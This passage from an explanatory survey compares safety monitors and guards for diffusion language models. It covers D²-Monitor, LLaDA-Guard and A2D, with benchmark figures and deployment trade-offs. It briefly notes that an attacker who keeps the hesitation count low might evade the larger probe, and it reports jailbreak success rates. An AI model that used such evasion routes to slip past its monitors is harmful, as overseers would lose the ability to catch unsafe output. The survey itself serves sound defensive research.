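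The number of hesitations is a good indicator of when the small probe is unreliable. In one comparison, its F1 was about 30 points lower on the cases with the most hesitations than on those with the fewest. The cases that the monitor sent to the larger probe also included a disproportionate number of deliberate attacks. The researchers don't know why hesitations arise, and they warn that an attacker who could keep the number low might avoid the larger probe.

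The training labels record whether the request is harmful, so the correct verdict on a harmful request is "unsafe" even if the model refuses it. D²-Monitor therefore checks requests using the hidden states that the model computes while answering, and its results don't show that it can tell a harmful answer from a refusal. It also uses all the filling steps before it gives a verdict. A product could start the larger probe as soon as the count passed the limit, but the researchers didn't test an early verdict.

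On WildGuardMix, which contains many deliberately misleading requests, the better version of D²-Monitor had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe requests) of 89% to 90% on three 8-billion-parameter LLaDA models and 83.5% on a 16-billion-parameter model. These scores were 1.4 to 2.7 points higher than those of the best competing probe. The intermediate steps contributed only part of this gain. Averaging all the steps instead of using only the last one raised a simple probe's score by 1 to 3.3 points on three models and lowered it by 0.5 points on the fourth.

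D²-Monitor takes very little compute, using fewer than a million parameters per request on average. A version of Llama Guard 3 with more than a billion parameters, retrained on the same data, did about as well on WildGuardMix but better on unfamiliar requests. On ToxicChat, which neither was trained on, the retrained Llama Guard scored 80.4%, while the two versions of D²-Monitor scored 73.2% and 75.3% with LLaDA-8B-Instruct. Liu and colleagues had adjusted D²-Monitor's thresholds on a separate part of ToxicChat, though they report that the exact settings made little difference.

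### A guard that fills in blanks

The guard itself can be a masked diffusion model. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built LLaDA-Guard from LLaDA-8B. Most guards read a text and predict a label. LLaDA-Guard starts with a label, blanks out some of the words and measures how well it can restore them. It does this for both "safe" and "unsafe", and chooses the label that makes the actual words more probable:

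score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

Suppose the guard blanks out 3 tokens of a 20-token answer. With the label "unsafe", it gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, which multiply to 0.03. With "safe", it gives them 0.25, 0.20 and 0.40, which multiply to 0.02. The natural logarithm of 0.03/0.02 is 0.405. The guard multiplies this by 20/3 to estimate the score for the whole answer. The result is 2.7, which corresponds to a 94% chance that the answer is unsafe.

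By default, LLaDA-Guard averages over three random sets of blanks for each of its two labels, so each verdict requires running an 8-billion-parameter model on the text six times, compared with once for an ordinary guard. Repeating the check after every filling step would therefore take a lot of compute.

The researchers trained it on 40,000 examples and tested it on other datasets. Its average F1 over three sets of requests and three of answers was 84.9%, compared with 84.8% for WildGuard and 82.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. On the three sets of answers alone, which matter more for an output filter, it averaged 89.3%, slightly below WildGuard's 90.4% and Qwen3Guard's 89.5%.

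Its confidence scores were more reliable, differing from actual accuracy by an average of 8.8 percentage points, compared with 13.8 for Qwen3Guard. It wrongly flagged 12% of harmless requests containing alarming words, while Qwen3Guard flagged 20% and WildGuard 23%. Its verdict on an answer was also less often affected by the request, in 6% of cases compared with about 30% for WildGuard, although guards with separate instructions for requests and answers mostly avoid this problem too.

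The main experiments used complete texts, as well as requests that the researchers revealed from left to right, 10% at a time. As more of a request appeared, LLaDA-Guard's score usually rose gradually, while WildGuard's and Qwen3Guard's scores often jumped to near certainty at one alarming phrase. These experiments did not include partly filled text with gaps in the middle.

Using LLaDA-Guard on such a canvas is a plausible next step, because it was trained on text with blanks in random places. But Lek and colleagues create those blanks by hiding known words, while the missing words in a draft haven't been chosen yet. The guard could score only the committed words, so its score still wouldn't show whether the blank in "Do □ mix bleach and ammonia" will become "not".

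### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Access it needs | Retrains the generating model | False alarms | Results on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2D | the model's weights | yes | 1.6% on XSTest with early rejection at 0.9 | large reductions on several attack sets |
| Refusal-Aware Early Commitment | token probabilities and the sampler | no | no figures for sensitive, acceptable requests | moderate reductions on HarmBench |
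| Adaptive steering and remasking | hidden states and the sampler | no | small increase for LLaDA; a fall from 33% to 24% on XSTest for Dream | large reductions for LLaDA, small ones for Dream |
| D²-Monitor | hidden states | no | lowest of the probes compared, according to its developers | F1 of 67% to 75% on two other sets |
| LLaDA-Guard | text only | no | 12% on harmless requests with alarming words | average F1 of 84.9% on six other sets |

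The attack figures for different methods aren't directly comparable. Three of the studies tested the same diffusion-specific attack on an unmodified LLaDA with HarmBench requests but reported success rates of 83%, 86% and 41%. They used different judges, and one allowed answers four times as long. Reductions within each study are more informative, and A2D's reduction from 83% to 1.3% is by far the largest. A developer who controls the model's training has good reason to try A2D first. A customer who receives only text can use LLaDA-Guard or an ordinary guard, but none of the other methods.

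Like other probes, D²-Monitor and the steering classifier work only with the model they were trained on, whereas LLaDA-Guard can check text from any model.

### Changing the text and checking it

A2D, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment and adaptive steering change what the model writes, while D²-Monitor and LLaDA-Guard produce a verdict and leave the text unchanged. The main results for the first three show how many attacks end in a harmful answer, which is different from a guard's recall. For example, a model trained with A2D might give a harmless answer without raising an alarm, or raise an alarm and still finish a harmful answer.

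A product can use both approaches, but the release decision should depend on a check of the final text. Adaptive steering can re-mask the first block, so a filter that releases finished blocks must wait until the system has decided whether to do so, and then check any replacement.

An early alarm is most useful when the rest of the answer would take a long time to generate. With the slow masked model from the previous section, abandoning a harmful canvas after one second would save more than five seconds, but with DiffusionGemma it would save almost no time. DiffusionGemma also has no masked positions, so developers would have to adapt A2D's training and the measurements at blanks before trying them on this model.

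A false alarm that leads to a refusal is just as harmful on a fast model as on a slow one. Because these signals often reflect the request more than the answer, it is safer to let the model finish the text and have a stronger guard check it before release.
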